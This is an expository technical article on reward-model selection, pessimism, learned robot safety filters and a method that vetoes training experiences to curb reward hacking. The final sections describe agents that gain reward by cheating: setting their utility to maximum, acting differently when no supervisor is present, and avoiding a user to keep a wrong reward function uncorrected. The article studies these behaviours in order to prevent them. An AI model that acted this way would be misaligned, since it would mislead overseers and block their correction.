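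The predictor's target mattered a great deal. When Yu and colleagues trained the predictor to match the output of a random network, as in the original exploration method, accuracy at N = 512 was 74.9 per cent at best, compared with 81.0 per cent when the target was the reward model's representation. A more powerful predictor reproduced the target more accurately but did slightly worse than a simple one, probably because it also learned to predict unusual answers, which makes them harder to detect.

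In a problem about laundry, the reward model ranked a long, detailed answer first out of 1,000, although it reached the wrong result and left out the required format for the final answer. The penalty moved it to 996th place. In a problem about a pet shop, the penalty moved a short, correct answer in the right format from 976th place to first.

These examples also suggest that some of the benefit comes from format. Yu and colleagues note that on easy problems most answers contain the right result but some don't present it in the required format, and that filtering by typicality removes many of these. This is useful, but it is a smaller achievement than recognizing bad reasoning.

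The researchers also prove that the method beats best-of-N in a simplified setting with normally distributed answers and linear rewards. In that setting, the reward model's errors only shrink the gain from selection, as in the first example above. The proof therefore doesn't cover what happened on BIG-Bench Hard, where more selection made the answers much worse.

### When the reward model is worse than no reward model

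If a reward model had no information about an unfamiliar task, its choices would be random and accuracy would be the same at every N. On BIG-Bench Hard, accuracy fell from 17.3 to 1.7 per cent as N increased, so the highest scores must have gone almost entirely to wrong answers. Yu and colleagues attribute this to features the reward model had learned to associate with quality, such as detailed explanations and step-by-step structure. On harder problems, an answer can have these features without being right. The experiment didn't test this explanation directly.

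A weak evaluator can be worse than none. Adding the reward model to typicality improved the result on GSM8K by 0.8 points at N = 512, but on BIG-Bench Hard it halved accuracy, from 22.1 to 11.0 per cent. The best weight for the reward model depends on whether the task is familiar, so someone has to find that out first. A filter that can detect unfamiliar tasks could ignore the reward model on them and return a typical answer instead.

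The predictor learns only which answers are common, not which are correct, so a mistake that the language model usually makes on a problem will pass. The BIG-Bench Hard result is also surprising, because the predictor was outside its training domain as well. Perhaps it favoured answers that looked like tidy solutions to school mathematics problems, and this happened to help. Tests with one language model and one main reward model are not enough to show that it would help elsewhere.

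### When pessimism rejects good answers

An unfamiliar answer may also be unusually good, but a penalty for unfamiliarity applies whether the answer is good or bad. The formula for normally distributed errors helps show when a penalty is justified. Suppose the true values have a variance of 1, and the reward model's errors have a variance of 1 on familiar answers and 4 on unfamiliar ones. Among answers that score 3, the familiar ones have an average true value of 1.5 and the unfamiliar ones 0.6. An unfamiliar answer would need a score of 7.5 to match the expected true value of a familiar one that scores 3.

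At a score of 0, however, familiar and unfamiliar answers have the same expected value, so the unfamiliar answer deserves no penalty, but the caution formula would still lower its score. Pessimism is most useful when a filter selects the highest score from many candidates, because that score is likely to be an overestimate. It is less useful when the filter judges a single candidate that nobody selected for its score, unless a mistake would be very harmful.

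More data also reduces the need for pessimism. *Bayesian transfer for offline Q-learning with multi-task Gaussian processes* (2026) compares a plain rule, which chooses the action with the highest estimated value, with a pessimistic rule, which first subtracts 0.75 times the standard deviation of each estimate. The training data covered one of the actions poorly. With the least data, the plain rule chose this action in 49 per cent of test states and the pessimistic rule in 23 per cent. With the most data, these rates fell to 2 per cent and 0.1 per cent, and the benefit of pessimism fell from 0.053 to 0.004 on the paper's measure of policy quality. Avoiding the poorly covered action was right in this benchmark, but the same rule would have lowered performance if that action had been the best one.

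*UBP2* (2026) trains simulated robots from preferences and gives them a bonus for trying plans whose outcome is uncertain. When the researchers made it pessimistic at test time by turning the bonus into a penalty, success fell from 86.2 to 51.0 per cent on one task and from 77.7 to 30.8 per cent on another, though results with the penalty varied widely. They suspect that their uncertainty estimate was good at identifying what the robot could still learn from but poor at identifying what was risky. Pessimism about a robot's predicted future states raises further problems because the predictions can be wrong.

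Theoretical guarantees for pessimism have a similar limit. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) analyses a version of best-of-N that ranks answers by a cautious lower estimate of their reward. The guarantee depends on how well the training data cover the best answers, though they needn't cover every possible answer. When a new language model writes better answers of a kind missing from the training comparisons, the guarantee weakens, and the filter may choose the answers most like the old model's.

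## Safety filters that rely on a learned model of the world

A reward model scores an answer that already exists, but a robot's safety filter has to score an action before the robot takes it, so it needs a prediction of what the action will lead to. In many recent designs, a world model learned from camera recordings makes that prediction. When the prediction is wrong, the filter may pass a dangerous action even if it scores the predicted outcome correctly.

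### From camera image to fallback

Suppose a robot has to pull blocks out of a Jenga tower. It is hard to write a formula for "about to topple", and raw camera images contain too many numbers to plan with directly. A latent safety filter works instead with a latent state, a compressed description of the scene that a neural network computes from the images. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, describe the process, which follows an earlier design by Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy:

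1. An encoder turns the current camera images into a latent state $z$, about 1,500 numbers in the robot-arm experiments.
2. The task policy, which does the robot's actual job, proposes an action. It can be a trained network or a person with a controller.
3. The world model predicts the latent state that would follow.
4. A safety value function $V$ scores the predicted state. A positive score means that some sequence of actions can still avoid failure, and a negative score means that none can.
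5. If the score is above a small threshold $\delta$, the robot carries out the proposed action. Otherwise a fallback policy, trained to keep the robot as far from failure as possible, chooses the action.

The score depends on a learned signal. Each moment in the recordings has a label of −1 if a failure is visible and 1 if not, and a classifier $\ell(z)$ learns to predict that label from the latent state. Like a reward model, the classifier is reliable only for the kinds of failure its examples cover.

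Reinforcement learning then trains the value function and the fallback policy inside the world model, so the robot doesn't have to knock down thousands of real towers to learn. In the robot-arm experiments, each simulated run began from a recorded state and lasted at most 30 steps. The filter has five learned parts (encoder, world model, failure classifier, value function and fallback policy), and errors in the first three carry over into the last two.

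### Why the value function keeps the worst moment

An ordinary value function adds up rewards, which suits a thermostat but not a safety filter. A robot that knocks over a vase and then works well for a minute would still have a high total. A safety value function keeps the worst moment instead:

$$V(z) = \min\left\{\ell(z),\ \max_a V(z')\right\}$$

Here $z'$ is the state that follows action $a$. The value of a state is the lower of its own safety margin and the best value reachable from it. Suppose the robot has only one possible course of action, with margins of 3, 1, −1, 2 and 4. The sum is 9, which looks good even though the robot fails at the third state. Applied backwards from the last state, the formula gives values of 4, 2, −1, −1 and −1. The value is therefore already negative two steps before the failure, despite the later recovery.

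This equation is hard to learn from samples, so researchers use a discounted version, the safety Bellman equation:

$$V(z_t) = (1-\gamma)\,\ell(z_t) + \gamma \min\left\{\ell(z_t),\ \max_a V(\hat z_{t+1})\right\}$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ ensures that repeated updates converge to a single solution, but it also weakens warnings about distant failures. Suppose the margins at successive steps are 3, 3, 3, 1 and −1, and the robot can't avoid the final failure. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the value four steps before the failure is 0.23, so the filter wrongly treats that state as safe. With $\gamma = 0.9999$, the value is almost exactly −1. Seo and colleagues raised $\gamma$ from 0.85 to 0.9999 during training.

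The equation also assumes that the robot will take the action with the best predicted outcome. If the world model predicts overly good outcomes for some actions, the maximum will tend to select those actions, just as best-of-N selection favours answers that the reward model scores too highly. In Seo and colleagues' experiments, a plain latent filter often overestimated the safety of unfamiliar actions, and its fallback policy then proposed them.

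### When the world model invents a way out

Seo and colleagues illustrate the problem with a simulated car that drives at constant speed and can only steer. It has to avoid a grey circle and a purple rectangle, but the training recordings never show it entering the rectangle. When the world model simulated a drive into the rectangle, the car jumped from the hazard to a safe place. The value function scores a simulated run by its worst moment, and this run contained no failure, so a filter trained on such runs would let the car drive into the rectangle.

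Researchers call this hallucination, a term borrowed from work on language models. Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, studied it with 427 hours of video from 210 simulated control tasks, 200 of which they used for training. They distinguish three kinds:

- In perceptual hallucination, the encoder represents an unfamiliar scene as a familiar one. A new maze may come out with the walls of a maze from the training data. This error exists before the world model predicts anything.
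- In action-marginalized hallucination, the predicted future hardly depends on the action. A filter would then give safe and dangerous actions much the same score.
- In scene-diverging hallucination, a longer simulation comes to include impossible events, such as a ball in the game Pong that jumps back into play after a point.

Hansen and Wang traced all three to gaps in the training data. They also found three warning signals that need no labels, including how much the prediction varies when the model starts from different random noise. On about 9,000 held-out sequences, all three signals tracked the actual prediction error.

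They also reduced hallucination by sampling the training data evenly by task instead of by frame, because the 20 largest tasks supplied 26 per cent of all frames and the 20 smallest only 0.7 per cent. To adapt the model to an unseen environment, they had it collect new data where the signals predicted hallucination, and as few as 50 recordings were enough. *MEND* (2026) describes a repair that works while the model is running, finding the suspicious patches of a predicted scene and moving only those towards valid states.

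Hansen and Wang's held-out sequences came from the training tasks. Results on these sequences show that the signals can detect situations that the training data barely covers, but not that they would respond if a familiar floor became slippery.

### Treating disagreement as danger

Seo and colleagues' own repair, UNISafe, treats predictions that the world model has no good basis for as failures. It adds an ensemble of five to ten small networks, each trained to predict the next latent state from the current state and the action. The networks start from different random weights, so they tend to agree where the data settle the answer and to disagree elsewhere. Each network predicts a range of outcomes $f_k$, and the uncertainty score is

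$$u = H\!\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} f_k\right) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} H(f_k)$$

where $H$ measures how spread out a prediction is. If all the networks predict the same wide range, because the outcome really is random, the two terms are equal and the score is zero. If five networks make equally sharp predictions that don't overlap at all, the score is $\ln 5$, or about 1.6. Randomness in the world therefore doesn't raise the score, but missing knowledge does.

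The score takes the action into account because a hallucinated state can look ordinary. Seo and colleagues tested this with a car whose recordings contained no failures. The filter recognised 95 per cent of the unsafe states with UNISafe, but only 56 per cent with a method that measured only how common each latent state was.

The threshold $\epsilon$ was set by conformal calibration on held-out recordings, 100 of them for a robot arm. For each of these 100 recordings, the calibration computed the uncertainty level that 95 per cent of time steps stayed below. The 96th smallest of these levels became the threshold.

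If a new run comes from the same source as the recordings, there is at least a 95 per cent chance that at least 95 per cent of its steps will stay below the threshold. This limits false alarms on familiar data but doesn't guarantee that the filter will detect unfamiliar hazards, since the calibration data contain none. The choice of threshold mattered a lot. When the researchers raised it by 0.3 in the car test, the filter recognised only 43 per cent of unsafe states.

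UNISafe then lowers the safety margin wherever uncertainty is high:

$$\tilde\ell(z,u) = \min\{\ell(z),\ \kappa(\epsilon - u)\}$$

The constant $\kappa$ is positive, so the margin becomes negative as soon as $u$ exceeds $\epsilon$. Because this happens during training, the value function learns to steer the robot away from unfamiliar situations before it reaches them.

In the main simulated test, a robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without dropping the top one. The table shows the percentage of runs with each outcome for two task policies, one trained by reinforcement learning and one that imitated successful recordings. The plain latent filter has no ensemble.

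| Task policy | Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | None | 58 | 41 | 1 |
| Reinforcement learning | Plain latent filter | 68 | 30 | 1 |
| Reinforcement learning | UNISafe | 72 | 20 | 8 |
| Imitation | None | 52 | 44 | 4 |
| Imitation | Plain latent filter | 42 | 51 | 7 |
| Imitation | UNISafe | 57 | 15 | 28 |

UNISafe had the fewest failures with both policies. The plain filter made the imitating policy fail more often. But UNISafe was so cautious that, with the reinforcement learning policy, it overrode the robot on 38 per cent of steps, compared with 7 per cent for the plain filter. With the imitating policy, its caution left more than a quarter of runs unfinished.

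On a real robot, Seo and colleagues replayed the actions from 50 recorded Jenga games in which the tower had collapsed. The tower collapsed again in 82 per cent of replays with the plain filter and 8 per cent with UNISafe.

UNISafe's advantage over the plain filter shrinks as the data improve. In another car test, the recordings consisted of 1,000 safe drives and a varying number of random ones, some of which ended in a crash. With 50 random drives, UNISafe's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on safe states and on unsafe ones) was 0.93, compared with 0.84 for the plain filter. With 500 random drives, both reached 0.97.

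A filter that treats unfamiliar situations as dangerous must also handle cases where every option is unfamiliar. If even the fallback action's uncertainty is above the threshold, UNISafe stops the robot so that a person can take over. In the Jenga setup, the robot kept working when the target block's colour changed, but it stopped when the scene changed more drastically.

### When the ensemble agrees on a wrong prediction

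Networks trained on the same data can also make the same wrong prediction. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) examined this in Dreamer, a widely used family of world models that includes the one in UNISafe. They trained models on four simulated movement tasks and had the models predict 50 steps at a time. They then ran the same actions in the physics simulator and compared the body positions.

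When a simulation began in an unfamiliar state, the ensemble's disagreement was high at first. It soon fell to the level seen in familiar situations, even though the predicted body positions were getting worse. This is probably because the simulated states drift towards regions that the training data cover well, where the networks agree even though the body's real state is different. The models also predicted higher rewards than the real simulator gave, perhaps because the data in those regions mostly show successful behaviour.

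UNISafe has some protection against this because its value function scores a simulated run by its worst moment, so high uncertainty at the start still counts later. But Berger and colleagues found that in runs from familiar states, disagreement stayed low throughout while the error grew. The protection doesn't help in such runs, because the measured uncertainty is never high.

*The Posterior–Prior Epistemic Gap* reports a similar failure in simulated driving. The world model lost track of obstacles as it simulated ahead. Ensemble disagreement did not help find them, scoring 0.52 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The car avoided none of the obstacles without direct access to their true coordinates.

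### Adjusting the threshold during operation

UNISafe's threshold stays fixed once the robot is at work. Another approach is to keep measuring how wrong the filter's predictions turn out to be and to adjust its caution accordingly. Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès published in 2021, does this with a simple rule. At each step, the filter allows for an error of up to $q_t$ in its prediction. One step later, it can compute the actual error. If the error was larger than the allowance, the step counts as a miss. The rule then updates a working level $\alpha_t$:

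$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \lambda(\alpha - \text{err}_t)$$

Here $\text{err}_t$ is 1 after a miss and 0 after a hit, $\alpha$ is the target miss rate, and $\lambda$ is the step size. The next allowance is the $1 - \alpha_{t+1}$ quantile of past errors.

With a target of 0.2 and a step size of 0.05, a miss lowers the working level by 0.04 and a hit raises it by 0.01. One miss at the start lowers the level from 0.20 to 0.16, so the allowance rises from the 80th to the 84th percentile of past errors. Five misses in a row at the start bring the level to zero, and the allowance becomes unlimited. Four hits cancel one miss, so the level stays steady only if about one step in five is a miss.

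Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, use these settings in a filter called ACoFi. Its value function $Q(z,a)$ scores an action in a given state. After the robot has acted and the next image has arrived, the safety Bellman equation gives an updated score for the same action:

$$R_t = (1-\gamma)\,\ell(z_t) + \gamma \min\{\ell(z_t),\ V(z_{t+1})\}$$

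ACoFi measures the error as $\max\{Q(z_t,a_t) - R_t,\ 0\}$, which is positive only when the earlier score was too high. As these errors grow, proposed actions need a higher score to pass.

In one test, a simulated car had to drive to a goal five times while its speed and steering varied at random, which they hadn't done in training. Over 16 runs of about 600 steps, the car averaged 2.4 unsafe steps with ACoFi and 3.4 with a filter that had the same value function but a fixed threshold. With only the steering disturbed, the averages were 1.7 with ACoFi and 4.8 with the fixed threshold.

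The difference was larger in a harder environment with randomly placed obstacles and movable cubes. Without a filter, the car spent 287 of 1,000 steps in unsafe states and reached an average of 5.9 goals. The fixed threshold reduced the unsafe steps to 140 and ACoFi reduced them to 36, but with either filter the car reached an average of only 1.2 goals, about a fifth as many as without one.

However, "unsafe" here means that the learned value function gave the state a low score, not that the car hit something. The theoretical guarantee has the same limit, because it bounds how often the learned value falls below ACoFi's prediction. Huriot and colleagues also trained the value function on the true distance to the nearest obstacle, so their tests left out the errors that a learned failure classifier would add.

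$Q$ and $R$ both come from a value function trained inside the same world model. If that model is wrong in a consistent way, the two scores can agree and still be wrong.

### Comparing predictions with what the camera shows

Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, measure the world model's error more directly. At each step, the world model predicts the next latent state $\hat z_t$. When the next image arrives, the encoder computes a latent state $z_t$ that takes the image into account. The distance between the two is the prediction error:

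$$e_t = \lVert z_t - \hat z_t \rVert$$

Adaptive conformal inference turns past errors into a radius, again with a target of 0.2 and a step size of 0.05. The filter then searches all latent states within that radius of the next prediction and uses the lowest safety value it finds. This is another form of pessimism, but here the degree of pessimism depends on how wrong recent predictions have been.

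Suppose the predicted next state has a safety value of 0.5, the threshold is 0.15, and the value can fall by up to 0.4 for each unit of distance. With a radius of 0.5, the lowest value is 0.3 and the action passes. If recent errors raise the radius to 1, the lowest value is 0.1 and the fallback takes over. A cap limits the radius because latent states far from the prediction may not correspond to anything physically possible. At the start of a run, the filter has no errors to learn from, so it sets the radius to the cap.

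Cao and Bansal first tested the idea on a simulated car that moved at 1.5 times its normal speed in a slippery zone. The world model had learned from 1,500 drives without such a zone. They compared their filter with three others (a plain latent filter, UNISafe and ACoFi), all of which let the car hit an obstacle in the run they describe. The table shows how the warning signals behaved.

| Filter | What the signal compares | Response in the slippery zone |
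|---|---|---|
| UNISafe | The predictions of several networks | Stayed below the alarm threshold until the collision |
| ACoFi | The value function and its own updated score | Stayed at zero for several steps |
| Cao and Bansal | The predicted state and the state inferred from the camera | Rose sharply on entry |

UNISafe's networks disagreed about as much inside the zone as outside it. The car's positions and steering commands were familiar, so the networks made the same wrong prediction. ACoFi's updated score was at least as high as the original, which suggested that the car was getting safer. Only the comparison with the camera showed that the car was moving farther at each step than the world model predicted. The filter then switched to the fallback early enough to steer around the obstacle.

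This is consistent with ACoFi's better results with random changes of speed, because those changes varied from step to step and the value function's training used true distances. The slippery zone is a consistent change in the physics, which is harder to detect from inside the model.

### The simulated arm and the real one

In a larger simulation, a robot arm had to pick up a globe and put it on a shelf without knocking over a vase. Cao and Bansal trained the world model and the failure classifier on 3,000 recordings, of which 1,286 ended in failure. They first tested the filters under normal conditions, where the only errors were the world model's ordinary mistakes. They then added two kinds of mismatch. In some runs, the world model's time step was twice or half the usual 0.1 seconds. In others, the filter received camera images from two or four steps earlier.

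Under normal conditions, the new filter had the fewest failures and about the same success rate as the others. The plain filter could intervene too late. In one run, it acted only after the vase had tilted too far to recover. The new filter intervened earlier, and an image reconstructed from its worst-case latent state showed the vase falling over.

With the added mismatches, the new filter had the highest success rate and far fewer failures than the plain filter and ACoFi. UNISafe had even fewer failures but left many tasks unfinished, because it kept classifying the situation as unfamiliar and handing control to the fallback until the arm stalled.

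The new filter also left more tasks unfinished than it did under normal conditions. Its fallback moved the arm back to a safe position, but nobody had trained the task policy to resume from there. Cao and Bansal argue that failures matter more than unfinished tasks because failures can't be undone, while a robot that hasn't finished can try again. This is reasonable for a vase on a shelf, but it would be less convincing for a car, since stopping on a motorway can itself be dangerous.

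In the hardware test, a robot arm had to tip a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. The world model and classifier learned from 350 successful and 150 failed attempts. Cao and Bansal replayed the recorded actions from other attempts and let the filters intervene. They tested four filters on 20 successful and 20 failed attempts in each of three conditions, for a total of 480 runs.

- In familiar conditions, every filter prevented many of the failures.
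- When the arm jerked the tomato out of the dustpan, the plain filter and ACoFi prevented few failures. Cao and Bansal's filter and UNISafe still prevented many.
- When the camera images were ten steps old (two thirds of a second), the best of the other filters prevented only half as many failures as Cao and Bansal's.

UNISafe's results fit its signal, which measures the disagreement among several networks. A violent jerk is an unfamiliar action, so disagreement rises. An old image still shows an ordinary scene, so disagreement should stay low. But when the camera feed lags behind the arm's movements, the world model's predictions soon stop matching it, and Cao and Bansal's filter measures that mismatch.

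With 20 attempts per condition, each attempt counts for 5 percentage points, so small differences mean little. Replays also favour UNISafe in one respect, because the recorded actions keep going and the arm can't stall as it did in the simulation. The researchers designed these tests to show the weaknesses of the other filters, and no independent group has repeated the comparison. Searching for the lowest value increased the computing time from about 18 to 40 milliseconds per step, which was still well within the robot's limit of 67 milliseconds.

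Prediction error has weaknesses of its own as a warning signal. It appears only after a prediction has gone wrong. In the example of the car and the purple rectangle, the error would appear once the car was already inside the hazard, while ensemble disagreement could warn beforehand. Prediction error also doesn't distinguish harmless surprises from dangerous ones. In one hardware run, it jumped when the tomato bounced around in the dustpan.

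Perceptual hallucination is another likely blind spot, because the prediction and the inferred state both depend on the encoder. If the encoder represents an unfamiliar scene as a familiar one, the two may match even though both are wrong. Combining prediction error with ensemble disagreement would cover more kinds of change, but each signal would add its own false alarms.

### How much the calibration guarantees

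The guarantee behind adaptive conformal inference is unusual because it makes no assumption about where the data come from. Over $T$ steps, the share of misses differs from the target by at most

$$\frac{\max\{\alpha,\,1-\alpha\} + \lambda}{T\lambda} = \frac{0.8 + 0.05}{0.05\,T} = \frac{17}{T}$$

with the settings used here. This is a tight limit for long runs and a loose one for short ones.

| Steps | Largest possible difference from the target | Highest possible share of misses |
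|---|---|---|
| 20 | 85 points | 100% |
| 50 | 34 points | 54% |
| 100 | 17 points | 37% |
| 1,000 | 1.7 points | 21.7% |

The real arm runs at 15 steps per second, so 100 steps take less than seven seconds. A robot can drop a tomato or knock over a vase well before the guarantee becomes useful. Even over a long run, the guarantee limits only the average rate of misses, so all of them could come in the few seconds when the robot is close to an obstacle. A miss means only that the prediction error was larger than the filter allowed for, so a miss is not necessarily an accident, and a low rate of misses doesn't prove that the robot is safe.

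The cap on the radius weakens the guarantee further, because once the radius reaches the cap it can't grow, however many misses follow. Cao and Bansal therefore set the cap from held-out recordings, with a two-step calibration like the one in UNISafe, and prove a combined bound. For the simulated arm, the share of misses has at least a 95 per cent chance of being no more than 30 per cent plus $17/T$. For the real arm, which had only 30 calibration recordings and looser settings, it has at least a 75 per cent chance of being no more than 45 per cent plus $17/T$. Over ten seconds, the real arm's bound allows misses on up to 56 per cent of steps.

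Unlike the basic rule, this combined bound assumes exchangeability, meaning that the new run could just as well have been one of the calibration recordings. The filter itself can break this assumption. When it intervenes, the fallback policy takes the robot into states that the original recordings may not contain, such as an arm backing away from a half-tilted vase. Cao and Bansal acknowledge this limit, and Wan and colleagues noted the same problem with filtered training data.

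One remedy would be to record new runs with the filter switched on and calibrate on those. But a new threshold changes when the filter intervenes, which changes the data again, so engineers might have to repeat the process several times.

### Constraints that change after training

All these filters keep the definition of failure they learned in training. If the owner of a cleaning robot decides that one corner of the table is now off limits, none of the warning signals can detect the change, so someone has to give the filter the new restriction.

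*AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) lets the user specify what must not happen with a picture, such as one of sweets lying in the forbidden corner. The encoder turns the picture into a latent state $z_c$, and the filter measures danger by how similar the current state is to $z_c$. Training uses randomly chosen images from the recordings as constraints, so the filter can use a single value function $V(z; z_c)$ to avoid whatever the picture shows.

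Similarity between raw latent states was a poor measure of danger, because two images can be alike in most respects and differ only in where the objects are, which is what matters here. Agrawal and colleagues therefore trained a small additional network to extract the relevant positions. In a test with a simulated car, this raised balanced accuracy from 0.76 to 0.94. A filter trained for one fixed constraint reached 0.97, only slightly higher than the more flexible filter.

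Conformal calibration then uses pairs of images labelled as similar to set how similar a state may be to the picture before it counts as a failure. A stricter setting makes the filter intervene earlier, and users can change the setting without retraining. The conformal guarantee covers only the similarity measure, not errors in the value function built on it.

With AnySafe, a real robot arm swept small objects across a table, and the objects came too close to the forbidden region less than 2 per cent of the time. The researchers also trained three fixed filters, each for a different region, and then chose a constraint between two of those regions, where only AnySafe detected the danger.

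AnySafe can adapt only to constraints that resemble images the world model was trained on. A picture of a spilled drink would be of little use if no training recording contained a liquid, because the world model couldn't predict which movements would cause a spill.

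## Using learned values to veto what an agent learns

An agent may keep learning even when a safety filter blocks its dangerous actions. If a faulty sensor gives the agent extra reward, training on that experience makes its value function favour the fault, so the function is no longer useful as a check. A filter can act earlier by selecting which experiences the agent trains on. One recent method predicts how a surprising experience would change the agent's behaviour, then evaluates the predicted behaviour using the agent's current values.

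### Judging a change by present values

*Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* illustrates the idea with methamphetamine. Its author expects that addiction would end his concern for his health and his family. Because he cares about both now, he counts that future as bad, however he would feel about it as an addict. The rule requires an accurate picture of the world, since a person's current values won't protect them if they mistake a pistol for a hair dryer.

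Researchers call this rule current utility optimization. A utility function scores how well things are going, and the agent judges every possible future by its current utility function. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) traces the rule to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that can rewrite any part of its own code. Hibbard (2012) showed that, under some usual assumptions, agents able to modify their utility functions will not choose to do so.

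Everitt, Filan and colleagues worked out which agents this applies to in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016). In their example, an agent plays chess through a text interface and receives a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. A bug lets the agent enter a command that sets its utility to 1 forever. Whether it does so depends on how it evaluates the future.

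| Agent | Judges the future by | Expects its later actions to change | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | Its future utility function | Either way | Gives itself top marks and neglects the task |
| Ignorant | Its present utility function | No | Damages itself by accident |
| Realistic | Its present utility function | Yes | Resists correction |

With a discount factor of 0.9, the hedonistic agent expects a total of 10 from the command, the highest value possible. The realistic agent foresees that the command would make it stop trying to win, which is a loss by its current standard. The paper proves that a realistic agent that starts with an optimal policy makes only harmless changes to itself, assuming it knows exactly what each change would do.

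A realistic agent also protects a utility function that is wrong. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues describe a gridworld in which the agent should collect diamonds but starts with a reward function that favours rocks. Walking past the user would correct the error, so the agent avoids the user and collects rocks. A variant of the agent, which they also describe, plans as if its present reward function would control all its later actions. It has no reason to avoid the user and ends up collecting diamonds.

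### Modification-Considering Value Learning

*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) turns this idea into a working algorithm for agents that store their experiences in a replay buffer and train on random samples from it. Each experience consists of a state, an action, a reward and the next state. Training on an experience changes the agent, so the algorithm treats it as a proposed self-modification.

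The evaluator combines a reward model $R_\psi$ with the agent's value function $Q_\theta$. For a simulated run of $n$ steps, its score is

$$\hat G_n = \sum_{t=0}^{n-1} \gamma^t R_\psi(s_t,a_t) + \gamma^n Q_\theta(s_n,a_n)$$

The first part adds up the predicted rewards during the run, and the second estimates everything that comes after it. The algorithm works as follows:

1. The agent acts and receives a new experience. If the reward is close to what the reward model predicted, the experience goes straight into the buffer.
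2. Otherwise, the program makes two copies of the agent and trains both for the same number of updates. One copy trains on the existing buffer and the other on the buffer plus the new experience.
3. The program simulates both copies from the same starting states, and the evaluator scores the runs. The evaluator stays frozen during this comparison.
4. If the copy that trained with the new experience scores at least as high as the other, the experience enters the buffer. If it scores lower, the program discards the experience and restarts the episode.
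5. The real agent and the reward model train on a sample from the buffer.

At first, Opryshko and colleagues trained only one copy and compared it with the current agent, but the copy sometimes did better simply because it had trained for longer. They restart the episode because a later hack in the same episode might otherwise go undetected. The buffer would be missing the discarded experience that connects the start of the episode to the later hack, so the copies might not learn how to reach it.

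The evaluator must first learn from experiences that contain no hacking. Without them, it can't distinguish real progress on the task from reward the agent got by cheating.

### How large a loss can get through

Suppose the evaluator's score for each copy is within $\varepsilon$ of its true return, meaning its return under the intended reward. Let $J_0$ be the true return of the copy trained without the new experience and $J_+$ that of the copy trained with it. The first copy then scores at least $J_0 - \varepsilon$ and the second at most $J_+ + \varepsilon$. Rejection is certain if the second number is below the first:

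$$J_+ + \varepsilon < J_0 - \varepsilon \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad J_0 - J_+ > 2\varepsilon$$

By the same reasoning, an experience that passes the filter can make the trained copy worse by at most $2\varepsilon$. The filter also never rejects one that would improve the copy by more than $2\varepsilon$.

The size of $\varepsilon$ depends on both parts of the evaluator. If the reward model is wrong by at most $\varepsilon_R$ at any step and the value function by at most $\varepsilon_Q$, then

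$$\varepsilon \le \frac{1-\gamma^n}{1-\gamma}\,\varepsilon_R + \gamma^n \varepsilon_Q$$

With a discount factor of 0.9, runs of ten steps, a reward error of 0.1 and a value error of 2, the reward model contributes 6.51 × 0.1 = 0.65 and the value function contributes 0.349 × 2 = 0.70. The total is 1.35, so rejection is certain only when the true loss exceeds about twice that, or 2.7.

If a shift raises the reward error to 0.5, the total becomes 3.95 and the threshold about 7.9. With rewards between 0 and 1, no return can exceed 10, so an experience could lower the agent's return by more than three quarters of the highest possible return and still pass the filter.

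A shift can also reverse the benefit of longer simulations. Lengthening them from 10 to 30 steps lowers the first threshold from 2.7 to 2.1, because the score relies less on the poor value function. But it raises the second threshold from 7.9 to 9.7, because the larger reward errors add up over more steps.

Each of the two errors is the maximum over all states and actions, so a single badly misjudged state can make the guarantee useless. Engineers can't measure these errors without knowing the intended reward. The formula also assumes an accurate simulator and enough runs to average out chance. In practice the filter should do better than the bound, because the same evaluator scores both copies from the same starting states, so many of its errors cancel. But the bound covers only one experience at a time, and many small losses could still add up.

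### Box Moving and six other tasks

Opryshko and colleagues tested the method on four gridworlds and three simulated robots. Each task offered a way to earn reward without doing what the designers wanted.

| Task | Intended aim | Way to cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Box Moving | Move a box upwards | Keep pressing a cell that pays +5, which moves the box down |
| Absent Supervisor | Reach a goal without crossing a punishment cell | Cross the cell when no supervisor is present |
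| Tomato Watering | Keep tomatoes watered | Use a bucket that makes every cell look like a watered tomato |
| Rocks and Diamonds | Bring diamonds to the goal, but no rocks | Flip a switch that changes a rock's reward from −1 to +10 |
| Reacher | Move a robot arm's tip to a target | Hold the tip in a small hidden region for 15 steps to earn +50 |
| Ant | Make a four-legged robot run forward | Strike the ground hard at speed, which triggers a sensor fault |
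| HalfCheetah | Make a two-legged robot run forward | Lower its front end at speed, which triggers a sensor fault |

The clean starting data for the gridworlds came from versions without the loophole. For the robots, random movements were enough because they were unlikely to trigger the fault or hold the arm in place.

The researchers ran each task with ten random seeds. They compared the filtered agent with an ordinary learner, an agent trained on the intended reward, and a frozen agent that stopped learning after the clean data. The ordinary learners cheated. In all seven tasks, the filtered agents performed about as well as those trained on the intended reward. The frozen agents did much worse on the robot tasks, so the filter must have let through a good deal of useful learning.

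Box Moving shows how the filter distinguishes useful surprises from harmful ones. The agent moves up and down, and stepping on an arrow moves the box in the arrow's direction. When the box reaches the top, it returns to the centre. In the safe version, the agent learns to move the box up. The full version adds the +5 cell at the bottom, and an agent that keeps returning to it also keeps stepping on down arrows.

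A copy trained on the +5 experience therefore moves the box down, and the evaluator gives it a lower score than the copy that keeps to the up arrows. In a third version, the +5 cell was at the top, where collecting the reward didn't interfere with moving the box up. The filter then accepted every experience, and the agent learned the best policy. A simpler filter discarded every experience with a surprising reward. This also removed useful information, and the agent never reached the best result in the full version.

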